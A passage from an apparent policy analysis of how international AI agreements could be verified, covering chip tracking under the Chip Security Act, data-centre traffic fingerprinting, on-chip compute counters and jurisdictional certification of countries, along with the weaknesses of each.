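The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some way to check where exported chips are, such as pings of this kind, inspections or statements by the company. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's trade group called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill,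 said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the group, had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, so an operator could move things before the auditors came. This criticism seems fair, although Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. Congress was still negotiating the text in mid-November.

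Even if a chip stays in the right place, the wrong person could be using it, so inspectors would need to know that D's engineers were running the job. They could visit C today and read the operator's billing records, which list the chips each customer used and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model, but researchers have not systematically tested this method on customers who try to disguise their work.

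A newer method would record everything that enters or leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. Inspectors capture all the traffic and store a time-stamped digital fingerprint of it.
2. The operator declares which jobs it ran.
3. If the inspectors ask, the operator has to show that those jobs account for the recorded traffic.

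This could expose a secret job in a declared data centre, but it could not find an undeclared data centre. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the declared jobs were lawful. They would also have to link the traffic from D to real people there, and D has no duty to help them.

The most precise tool would be a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that recorded its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one, and another four years before enough chips had it. A treaty that began in 2027 would have to work without such counters for years. The draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues covers such gaps by requiring owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't tell whether the chips are doing something forbidden. That would work in C, but the operator would also lose lawful business.

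Inspectors have the least chance of finding the weights. None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms locates copies of a model, since they all deal with hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable hard drive. Inspectors have their best opportunity at the data centre in C, before the four deliveries, when they can still limit who receives a copy and in what form. Once the weights reach B and D, A and C have only the recipients' word about what happens to those copies.

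### Certifying countries instead of ventures

A treaty could avoid much of this investigation by judging countries instead of individual projects. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call this jurisdictional certification. They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted them in law and could enforce them. National regulators would oversee the companies.

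Certified countries would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips and models to them. The idea comes largely from aviation and shipping. The American aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can keep their airlines out if they don't. Foreign ports can delay or exclude ships from a country that neglects maritime standards. States could certify one another directly, but Trager and colleagues prefer that an international body do it, with national checks as an optional extra.

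To earn a certificate under the example standards, a country would have to require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. If A and C had certificates, the venture would need all three licences, and its data centre could not serve an unlicensed firm. Because the same laws would cover this venture and the next, A and C would not have to negotiate a special treaty for each one. The Urenco governments negotiated one each time their technology went to a new country.

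B and D would have a reason to change their laws even if nobody could force them to, because without certificates they could lose access to chips, models and customers in A and C. A small country that couldn't afford its own AI regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor its firms.

The import rule needs more careful drafting, though. In one passage, Trager and colleagues would require the AI behind a product to have been trained in a certified country. In another, they would admit only AI products whose whole supply chain lies in certified countries. Suppose the company wants to sell the finished model to customers in A. The model passes the first version because it was trained in C, but fails the second because the engineers worked in D. A venture that hires people remotely could therefore lose its main market if a treaty uses the second version.

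Punishing a country that breaks a treaty usually takes political effort, and each member would rather another country made it. Trager and colleagues suggest that countries should have to write the trade restrictions into their own law to get a certificate. The restrictions would then apply automatically to any country that lost its certificate, and other governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade law allows this under its exceptions for safety and national security, as long as the restrictions are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism.

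Evidence from other industries is encouraging but limited. Countries' compliance with the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. Customs officers can see which country an aircraft or ship comes from, but not which AI model helped to design a machine part. If the partners published the model's weights, firms in certified countries could use it in secret, and the import rule would be nearly impossible to enforce.

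Certification also covers only civilian AI, so if B's armed forces took over the fund's copy and developed it further, that work would be outside the system. Another weakness is that a certificate applies to a whole country. If C supervised every data centre well except this one, the organisation would have to either overlook the failure or cut off C's entire AI industry. To avoid that choice, the organisation would need milder penalties, such as a public warning or a deadline, and large countries would probably receive these more often than small ones.

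The system also needs the main chip suppliers to stay in it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) discusses shared export controls of this kind and finds them difficult to protect against a member that later changes its mind. Trager and colleagues warn that the stricter version of their plan could unravel if a few large markets left.

In 2023 they also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon license developers themselves. The US federal government has so far chosen a voluntary accord, so the United States might not qualify for a certificate under their example standards. An organisation that refused to certify the United States would lose the country whose export controls cover most advanced chips. It could start with standards weak enough for Washington to accept, or with a smaller group of countries with less to withhold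 from outsiders.
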